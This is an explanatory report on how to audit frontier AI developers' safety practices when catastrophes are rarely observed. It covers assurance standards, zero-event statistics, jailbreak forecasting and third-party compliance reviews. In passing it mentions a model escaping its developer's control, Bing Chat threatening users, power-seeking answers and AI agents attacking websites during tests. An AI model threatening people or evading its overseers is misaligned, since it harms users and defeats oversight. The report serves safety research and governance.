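# How to audit frontier AI developers' safety practices when harms are rarely observed

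## What a safety audit of an AI developer is, and why missing harms make it hard

A safety audit of an AI developer is a qualified outsider's examination of how well a company that builds powerful AI systems keeps them from doing serious damage. The auditor has access to documents, systems and staff that the public does not, compares the findings with a standard, and writes a conclusion that other people can rely on. This report is about audits of frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The dangers that draw the most attention are catastrophic, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

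Legal requirements for such audits are very new in the United States. Illinois was the first state to adopt one, in an act its governor signed in July 2026. The largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In September, California set rules on who may conduct AI audits but did not require developers to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Several bills in Congress would add federal audits, but Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none has become law.

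Auditors of AI developers must vouch for a company's protection against catastrophes that have never happened, and that may not happen soon enough for anyone to learn which audits were good.

### Who takes part, and what the auditor examines

Accountants have a general standard for audit-like work outside financial statements, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Under it, every engagement has a responsible party, a practitioner who does the examining, and intended users who will act on the result. In a safety audit of an AI developer, the developer is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner, and the users are the regulator, the public, customers, investors and insurers. The regulator often has a second role, since it may write part of the standard the developer is audited against and can punish a developer that falls short.

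The accounting standard lets the responsible party hire the auditor, and in AI the developer usually does. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of California's auditor laws, is uneasy about evaluators signing contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, because this can give them a conflict of interest.

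An auditor can test whether a developer's model has dangerous capabilities and whether it refuses dangerous requests. The auditor can also examine the protections around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and limits on who may use what. Security matters separately, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run it without any of those protections. An audit can also cover who decides on a release, who can stop one, and what happens when an engineer raises a warning. A control is any safeguard or procedure that a company uses to prevent, detect or limit harm, from a filter to a release meeting.

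An auditor can learn little about one of these areas from a good result in another. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that tests of a model do not protect its weights from theft. An audit of monitoring can establish whether the company would catch users who trick the model into misbehaving, but not how often such tricks succeed. A review of governance can miss failures in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on paper but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them.

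Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for cases where an auditor judges part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole company. For example, an auditor might find the flagship chatbot well protected but miss a riskier research model that runs inside the company with broader permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess whole organisations. They found that outside assessments up to December 2025 concentrated on technical systems, often on models alone.

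### The parts of an audit

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" broadly, to mean a qualified party's systematic examination of evidence about an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a written conclusion. The purpose of an audit is assurance, which is justified confidence for people who cannot inspect the evidence themselves. Other writers define these terms differently. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) treats an audit as one kind of assurance engagement, ordinarily for financial statements. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, reserve "audit" for a retrospective and somewhat punitive check on outcomes, and use "assurance" for a constructive review of processes and outcomes throughout a system's life. The Illinois and California laws use "audit" in the broad sense, applying it to a review of internal controls.

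ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists five elements that any assurance engagement needs: three parties, a subject, suitable criteria, enough good evidence and a written report. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until specialists have spent 200 hours trying, and failing, to extract weapons advice from it. The subject is the release decision, and the criterion is the promise. The evidence might be test logs, minutes of the release meeting, interviews, and the results when the auditor repeats the attack for a few hours. The auditor then reports whether the developer kept its promise.

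Criteria are the rules, commitments or thresholds against which the auditor judges. The IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Reliable" means that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results with them, and "complete" means that they leave out nothing likely to affect the users' decisions. The 200-hour promise is reliable, but it may be badly incomplete if the specialists knew nothing about biology. "The risk of catastrophe must be acceptably low" covers everything the public cares about, but two competent auditors could disagree indefinitely about whether a developer had met it. The IAASB rules out vague expectations as criteria, and an auditor cannot make up for unsuitable criteria by working harder.

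Evidence also varies in strength. Watching a control operate is stronger evidence than asking an employee whether it operates, and a record made at the time is stronger than a later recollection. Under the accounting standard, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period under review, and the practitioner offers no view on whether the process will keep working afterwards. This limit matters a great deal for AI because a catastrophe would occur after the period under review.

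Accountants also grade how sure they are. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to push the chance of a wrong sign-off down to an acceptably low level, and then states a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects," with a given law. The IAASB describes this as a high level of assurance that still falls short of certainty. Limited assurance involves less work and gives substantially less confidence, and its conclusion takes a negative form. The practitioner reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company failed to comply. (Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of their own, the AI Assurance Levels.)

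Limited assurance about a developer means that an auditor made a modest search and found no failure to meet the criteria. Readers can easily mistake this for a finding of safety, but how strong the evidence is depends on how hard the auditor looked and whether the search could have found a failure.

### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Auditors of AI developers get most of their material from two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish and follow one. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists the required contents, which include risk thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its models.

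A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. A company uses a safety case to argue that what it has done is enough, whereas a framework sets out what it will do.

### Compliance, and three meanings of "risk-based"

In a compliance-based audit, the auditor determines whether the developer did what a rule or its own policy requires. In the Illinois audits, for example, the auditor must evaluate "substantial compliance" with the act and assess internal controls. California's definition of a covered AI audit also concerns the controls a company needs to comply with state law. In a risk-based audit, the auditor determines whether the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, is acceptably low.

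The answers can differ for the same company. For example, a developer might fully comply with a framework that is far too weak, or break the law by publishing a document late without affecting anyone's safety.

Unfortunately people also use "risk-based" for two other things, and the debate gets muddled as a result.

- Lawmakers scale rules to risk. California, New York and Illinois define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and Illinois puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Such thresholds settle who has to comply. They leave open what an auditor should conclude.
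- Auditors plan their effort by risk. Gomez and colleagues describe the professional norm for internal auditors, who typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three. "Risk-led planning" is a clearer name for this. It works just as well when the final question is one of compliance.
- Auditors give an opinion on the risk itself. Here the level of danger is the subject of the conclusion, and someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable.

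The law will require an Illinois audit to be risk-based in the first of these ways, and a sensible auditor will also plan it by risk, but its conclusion will still be about compliance. The word "risk" can also mislead because accountants planning their work usually use it to mean the risk that a company's statement is materially wrong. That risk could be low even when a developer's situation is very dangerous, as long as the developer describes it accurately.

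### What happens when outcomes do not arrive

In many other fields, harms happen often enough to reveal an audit's mistakes. If an inspector passes a restaurant kitchen with a faulty refrigerator, customers may fall ill within days. Many cases never reach a health department, but enough do that officials can trace the outbreak to the refrigerator and ask why the inspector missed it. Large employers have some workplace injuries every year, so investigators can compare injuries at sites with good and bad audit scores, and drop a checklist that doesn't predict them.

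Industries with good oversight today often improved it after people died. Brundage and colleagues recount that American regulators began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a 1937 medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, and that aviation standards rose sharply after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. They hope AI auditing can improve without a catastrophe first.

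Suppose a frontier developer has operated for three years and logged no serious incidents. The empty log has at least four possible explanations, and each requires different work from an auditor.

Harms may be missing because they are rare. If catastrophes are unlikely in any given year, most careless developers will also have clean records, since a few years without a catastrophe are consistent with a wide range of underlying risks. An auditor who approves everything and one who investigates for months will both have no disasters among their clients, so nobody can use outcomes to choose between them. Even perfect access to the company's files would not help much, because the missing information does not exist yet. The auditor has to rely on tests, arguments about how a disaster would unfold, or experience from elsewhere.

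The harm may also come long after the audit is finished. Someone who learned something dangerous from a model this year might use it in three years, and a spy agency might hold stolen weights for years before using them. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so by then the system the auditor examined will probably be out of use, and the people who ran it may have left. This makes it hard to judge the audit by what happened later, even when the harm does occur. The auditor can at least insist that the company keep its records, and can put an expiry date on the audit's conclusion.

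A third explanation is that the harm has already happened, but nobody knows about it or can connect it to a model. Investigators of a cyberattack may never learn which AI system, if any, wrote the malicious code. Brundage and colleagues write that research secrets have been stolen from at least two frontier AI companies, and think many similar cases remain unknown to the public. This is perhaps the worst possibility for an auditor, because the log then depends as much on how well the company detects harm as on how safe it is. A company that monitors badly will have a cleaner log than one that monitors well. The auditor therefore has to test the monitoring before drawing conclusions from the log, for instance by staging an incident and seeing whether anyone notices, and deeper access does help with this.

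Finally, the safeguards may have worked, and the log is empty because attackers tried and the filters stopped them. The developer deserves credit if this is true, but the log would look the same if no competent attacker had ever tried. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs a record of serious attempts and how they ended, or has to mount an attack. Safeguards that work can also lose their funding, since a manager who sees no incidents may conclude that they are a waste of money.

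In practice the explanations will overlap. A developer may have a clean record partly because its filters are good, partly because it was lucky, and partly because it never discovered one or two thefts.

### Three positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what auditors should do. Some think auditors should check only what they can verify, such as whether developers follow rules and published commitments. Two auditors can agree on whether a company ran a required test, even when there is no history of disasters to draw on. The weakness of this approach is that following procedures may not reduce harm. In their own framework, Kim and colleagues treat it as a widely accepted premise that good processes shape how systems later behave, and acknowledge that proving it would require long studies across many fields.

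A second view is that an auditor must determine whether the danger is acceptable, because that is what the public wants to know, and that answering an easier question is not enough. Defenders of this view have to explain where the estimate of danger would come from and how anyone would find out if it was wrong.

Supporters of a third approach would rely less on specifying what auditors do and more on giving someone a stake in the outcome. An insurer that must pay for a disaster, or a private verifier that could lose its licence over one, has a reason to examine developers closely. California has started on licensing with a voluntary tier of state-credentialed "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. But a penalty for bad outcomes is a weak incentive while those outcomes are rare, delayed or hidden.

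Which position looks best depends on several questions that are at least partly empirical:

- How much does a clean record prove? If it proves a lot, insurers and regulators can reward it. If it proves very little, rewarding it mostly rewards luck.
- Can near misses stand in for harms? In 2026 AI agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing their hacking abilities. Events like these might give auditors the feedback that catastrophes do not, or they might have little to do with the worst risks.
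- Do audited procedures reduce harm in industries where somebody can count the injuries? The case for compliance audits rests heavily on the answer.
- What can a test result, a document or an interview establish about a risk that has never materialised? A verdict on residual risk can be no better than its inputs.
- How much access do auditors need, and will developers grant it? All three positions assume that an outsider can find out what goes on inside the company.

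## What a record without disasters can prove

Developers can fairly point out that none of their models has caused a catastrophe. How much this proves is mostly a matter of simple arithmetic that isn't specific to AI. Engineers who build aircraft software ran into its consequences decades ago.

### The limit for zero events

Suppose that every trial carries the same chance p of a failure, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. How large could p be before a clean run of n trials became a real surprise? Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit:

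p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For reasonably large n, the limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

For catastrophes, we can treat one year of operation by one developer as a trial. If five frontier developers each go three years without a catastrophe, that gives 15 developer-years, and the upper limit is about 18% per developer per year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the five causes a catastrophe would be 63% every year. An industry this unsafe would still have a 1 in 20 chance of getting through its first three years without a catastrophe, which is the same record we would expect from a safe industry.

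| Clean record | Highest yearly risk per developer that it leaves open |
|---|---|
| One developer, 3 years | 63% |
| Five developers, 3 years | 18% |
| Five developers, 20 years | 3% |
| Five developers, 6,000 years | 1 in 10,000 |

The last row comes from solving the formula for the number of developer-years. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe.

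These limits are the highest rates consistent with the record, and the true rate may be a tiny fraction of 18%. The pooled calculation also assumes that the five developers are equally risky. If four of them were perfectly safe, the record would be consistent with a yearly risk as high as 63% at the fifth.

Counting queries instead of years does not make a record without disasters stronger evidence of safety, because smaller trials lower the bound on risk per trial and raise the number of future trials by the same factor. If a developer's models have answered a trillion queries without a disaster, the rule of three puts the risk per query below 3 in a trillion. But if the developer expects another trillion queries over the next three years, the record is still consistent with an average of up to three catastrophes in that time.

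If investigators would notice a catastrophe and trace it to a model only half the time, the limit for the five developers doubles to about 36%.

### Comparing a clean record with a test

An auditor usually knows more about a developer than the length of its clean record, and can use Bayes' rule to combine the different pieces of evidence. The auditor starts with the odds of one hypothesis against another and multiplies them by how many times more probable the new evidence is under the first than under the second.

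Suppose an auditor can't tell whether a developer is careful, with a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000, or careless, with a risk of 1 in 100. A careful developer has a 99.97% chance (0.9999³) of going three years without a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 97.03% chance (0.99³). A clean record is therefore only 1.03 times as likely if the developer is careful. An auditor who started out thinking the two were equally likely would end up 50.7% confident that the developer is careful, having learned almost nothing from the record even though the risks differ by a factor of 100.

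Now suppose the auditor stages a theft of model weights to see whether the security team notices, and that careful developers pass this test 95% of the time and careless ones 40% of the time (both figures are invented). A pass favours the careful hypothesis by about 2.4 to 1, which raises the auditor's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 70%. It would take about 87 clean years to learn as much from the record. A failed test would be even more informative, since it favours the careless hypothesis by 12 to 1.

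The comparison depends heavily on the invented figures. Measuring how often careless developers pass would require another way to identify which developers are careless, and no list of them exists yet. Testing has an advantage because controls operate every day, so an auditor can sample them as often as the budget allows.

A clean record is more useful as evidence against very high risk. A developer with a yearly risk of 20% has only a 51% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for three years, and a 3.5% chance of avoiding one for 15. A long clean record can therefore rule out a risk that high, but it is very poor at distinguishing a developer with an unacceptable risk of 1 in 100 from one that is truly safe.

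### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a program that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a program runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers running a single copy should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they should expect to wait 114 years, and the equipment is usually too expensive to run more than ten.

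Butler and Finelli allow for an exception: testing becomes feasible if a system receives few inputs in service and engineers can run those inputs much faster than real time. If the program needed only one input a day, and each took a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time would fall to 1.32 years. The exception doesn't help with flight control software, which takes around ten inputs a second. It doesn't obviously help with chatbots either, since they answer billions of queries a day.

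*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion with Bayes' rule. It considers an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for a time t₀. The chance that the program survives a further time t is then t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so 1,000 hours without failure justify only even odds on another 1,000, and even odds on a billion more hours require a billion hours of observation.

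For an AI developer that has gone three years without a catastrophe, the formula gives a 50% chance of one in the next three. Few people think the risk is that high, even among those who worry a lot about AI. The formula assumes no prior opinion about the risk, but people have one, and it accounts for nearly all of their confidence. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

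A developer's record of producing safe models might also give some confidence in its next one. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about its success rate, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose process had produced eight safe models could therefore claim 90% for the ninth. But this requires evidence that each of the eight met the safety target, and a few months without incident after release aren't enough to show that.

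According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate very high reliability with such tests.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, calculates how many test miles it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the same rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, because real fleets do have fatal crashes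 and the test has to compare two small rates.

Common harms take far less driving to assess. Human drivers were involved in 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and the same fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month. Near misses appeal to auditors of AI for the same reason, since they happen more often than disasters.

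Kalra and Paddock also had a natural unit of exposure (the mile) and an established human crash rate to compare against, both of which an AI auditor lacks. Even so, they concluded that self-driving car developers could not "drive their way to safety" and that uncertainty would remain after every available test. They recommended pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence came in.

### Changing models and dependent trials

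These calculations assume that the trials are alike and independent. Neither assumption is close to true for AI developers, and both errors make a clean record look like stronger evidence of safety than it is.

If a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, three years of operation cover about ten models. The early ones may have had clean records for reasons unrelated to safety. A chatbot too weak to help anyone build a weapon won't do so even without safeguards, so its clean record isn't evidence that the safeguards on a stronger successor work.

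The conditions around a model change too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that users adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs, people find unintended uses for it, and its developers connect it to other software. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that varies over time requires even more testing than a constant one, because testers must estimate it separately for each period.

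Engineers who fix one fault may also introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no upper limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards. They also found that debugging has diminishing returns, because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and engineers remove them first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Similarly, AI developers who patch each jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into misbehaving) as it appears may leave open the attacks that testers rarely find.

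Dependence between developers reduces the effective number of trials. Frontier companies train their models in similar ways and face many of the same attackers. In the extreme case where a catastrophe in any year would strike all five or none, their 15 developer-years would count as only three, and the upper limit would rise from 18% to 63%. The real limit is presumably between 18% and 63%, but nobody knows where.

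Dependence also matters when a developer relies on layers of protection. Suppose an attacker has to get past the model's own refusals, a filter and a monitoring team, and each misses one attack in 100. Multiplying these rates to conclude that one attack in a million gets through is valid only if the layers fail independently.

Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software in the same way, by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini offer the possible explanation that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. A cleverly disguised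 request for weapons advice could likewise be hard for both a model and the filter around it to recognize.

Testing doesn't easily reveal this kind of dependence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Engineers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

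### Getting more out of limited evidence

If so much depends on prior beliefs, an auditor can at least use them cautiously. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that engineers can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so their confidence in it should be treated formally. In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert specifies as little of the prior as possible, and the analyst makes pessimistic assumptions about the rest.

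An expert who has studied a developer might be 90% sure that its yearly risk of catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000, but have no view on how high the risk is if this bound is wrong. An analyst assuming the worst case consistent with this would set the risk at exactly 1 in 10,000 if the expert is right, and treat catastrophe as certain if the expert is wrong. The chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is then about 10%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong.

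One clean year rules out certain catastrophe, so the analyst has to use the next-worst assumption. The worst case falls to about 1.1% after three clean years and about 0.26% after 15. Clean records lower the estimate much more here than in the earlier results, because a few quiet years rule out the most extreme possibilities. Progress then slows, and reaching 0.02% would take about 400 clean years. The method also can't supply the expert's initial 90%, which has to come from tests or from an understanding of how the developer works.

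Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to extract more information from the tests themselves. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. If a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries and sees no harmful answer, the rule of three still allows a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 270 harmful answers in 90,000 queries. Jones and colleagues wanted to do better than this by no longer scoring each query as a pass or a fail. A model's answers vary at random, so a query that it refuses today may produce a recipe on the five-hundredth attempt. Some failed attacks therefore come much closer to succeeding than others, and the closest ones are a clue to what a larger number of attacks would achieve. The method has four steps:

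1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. The statistical theory of extreme values gives reasons to expect a line.
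4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The researchers tested this method on queries a language model wrote about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

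The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These large ratios were small absolute differences because the probabilities were mostly tiny. But the ratios still matter to an auditor of rare harms, who is concerned with small probabilities.

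Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast whether unusual instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers, but only on multiple-choice questions. They warn that a model may behave differently on open-ended tasks.

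The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model's defences. An attacker has every reason to break both assumptions. The larger sets were also at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but lacked the resources to check. Finally, the method forecasts harmful answers, not catastrophes. Someone still has to act on an answer to cause a catastrophe, and the method doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

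Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could update the forecasts during deployment, using real queries, which would make changes in users' behaviour less of a problem. Vadlamani and colleagues also want auditing in general to be continuous, with statistical monitoring for violations of a defined constraint. They acknowledge that someone has to define the constraint first. Regulators have written numerical tests for fairness, but a lot of work on AI safety still assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

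### Should regulators wait for evidence of harm?

None of this shows that the risk is high. A developer with a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million would also have a clean record, and each year without a disaster is slight evidence in the developer's favour.

In politics, however, people often treat the absence of observed harm as a reason to hold off on regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe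 from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors would require strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt "highly committal policy" on it.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a harm that has never occurred can't be measured. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986. Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. By the zero-event formula, nine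 successful launches are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch.

Calls for more evidence on AI have been compared with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it isn't evidence of whether a particular AI risk is real.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a type of deployment. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, such as by requiring them to register models, report incidents or submit to independent risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, because these produce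 the missing evidence.

The two camps may disagree less on this point than they seem to. Bommasani and his co-authors reserve their high standard for highly committal policies, and they too call for incident reporting and monitoring, although they don't specify what regulators should do about either. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing data also counts against confident claims that the risk is negligible.

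The remaining disagreement is largely about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues argue that the burden is light, and that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on their list. This is convincing for registering a model, which takes some paperwork, but less so for a yearly audit with deep access to a company's systems, which will take up a lot of skilled people's time. And if failing an audit can block a release, the audit is a substantive rule by Casper and colleagues' own definition, and the case for demanding evidence is stronger.

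## Checking whether developers follow the rules and their own commitments

An auditor can learn very little from an absence of disasters, but developers make safety decisions every day. They run tests, approve releases, grant access to model weights and close security alerts, and most of this leaves records. In a compliance-based audit, the auditor checks these records against the law or the developer's own framework.

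One advantage of this approach is that an auditor can observe a developer's conduct even when outcomes are missing. An auditor can check whether the developer finished its bioweapons test before the release, even though nobody knows how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe. A second auditor with the same logs should reach the same answer, so a regulator who distrusts the first auditor can pay for a repeat. Repeats are especially useful in AI because accidents are unlikely to expose a careless auditor. A government can also act on a breach before anyone gets hurt. To penalise a skipped test, it only has to prove that the developer promised the test and didn't run it, which is much easier than proving that the test would have prevented an attack.

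Compliance is also indirect evidence of whether a developer keeps promises that outsiders can't easily check, such as a promise to take staff warnings seriously. A developer that breaks easily checked promises shouldn't be trusted much to keep the others.

### Third-party compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The paper mainly covers voluntary checks, which it calls reviews, and does not address whether the framework itself is good. By May 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

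Homewood and colleagues expect companies to follow their frameworks more closely if they know a reviewer is coming. They cite research finding that employees perform better when they anticipate an audit, and that some tell an outsider about problems they kept from senior managers. The research was done in other kinds of workplaces, but the effect seems likely to carry over to AI companies.

Reviews could also reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety. Some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released, so a developer that believes its rivals are cutting corners has an excuse to do the same. Credible evidence that rivals are keeping their promises would weaken that excuse. Reviews would also inform the company's own directors, who may know little more than the public about what staff do day to day.

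Compliance reviews have drawbacks. A reviewer who learns how a company protects its models could leak or misuse that knowledge. In a case that Homewood and colleagues cite, an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access sensitive banking data from Capital One. Reviews also take up managers' and lawyers' time, and some of the cost is the same however small the company is. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or because they would all profit from a launch. A reviewer may also pass a large client that falls short in order to keep its business.

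No existing type of firm is an obvious choice to review developers' compliance. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling secrets, but low on knowledge of AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, know AI well but had never conducted a compliance review. Law firms are good at interviews and investigations, and security firms at finding technical weaknesses, but both lack expertise in frontier AI. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm.

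This creates a difficulty that they don't fully resolve. They count an evaluation firm's existing relationships with developers as an advantage, but they also advise companies to avoid reviewers who sell them other services, including model evaluations. The firms that know the most about a developer's models will often be the ones it already pays. (METR is also among the affiliations of the paper's own co-authors.)

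The evidence a reviewer sees limits what they can conclude. Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company intends to govern itself. Process documents and approval emails show how it has tried to carry out those intentions, while interviews and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish, show what people actually do. System logs and model tests let the reviewer check these findings against the technology itself. A reviewer who saw only organisation charts could confirm that the company has a release committee without learning that the committee hadn't met in months.

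Companies would also have to choose how much to publish. Confidentiality helps reviewers because staff are more open when the findings won't end up in the news. Nuclear plants undergo peer reviews by an industry association, WANO, which keeps the results confidential. But a secret review gives the public no assurance, and announcing only that one took place gives hardly any. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the most ambitious companies publish a summary and share the details with governments and large customers under confidentiality agreements.

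### Following one clause from wording to finding

Almost any framework could include the clause "no release before test X is complete". Even with a clause that looks this easy to check, the auditor first has to settle what the words mean.

"Release" might cover a public launch, a preview for ten customers, a minor update, or use by the developer's own engineers. Illinois law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access mainly for research or evaluation. Under that definition, a model used only by its developer's employees hasn't been deployed, even if thousands of them use it every day. "Complete" is also ambiguous. The developer might have run every question in the test, most of them, or all of them without anyone reading the results. It might also have tested an early version of the model and then trained it for another month.

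The auditor should get the company to commit to a meaning in writing before opening any logs, or the company can pick whichever meaning fits what it did. A testable criterion might read as follows:

> For every model version that answered a request from outside the company this year, all of test X ran on that same version, and a named reviewer accepted the results, before the first outside request.

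Next the auditor needs a full list of releases, and shouldn't rely on the safety team to supply it. Suppose the safety team lists 380 releases, most of them small updates, but the servers that deliver models to customers show 400. An auditor who sampled from the shorter list would miss any lapse among the other 20, however large the sample. Those 20 are also the most likely to have skipped the test, since the safety team may not have known about them. The auditor should examine all 20 and draw the sample from the longer list.

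The auditor then picks 59 of the 400 at random, without telling the company in advance which ones. For each release, the auditor finds when the test finished, when the reviewer accepted the results, and when the first outside request was made. Automatic logs are better than a spreadsheet that staff can edit. The auditor might also rerun test X on a few archived versions to see whether the results match the ones on file.

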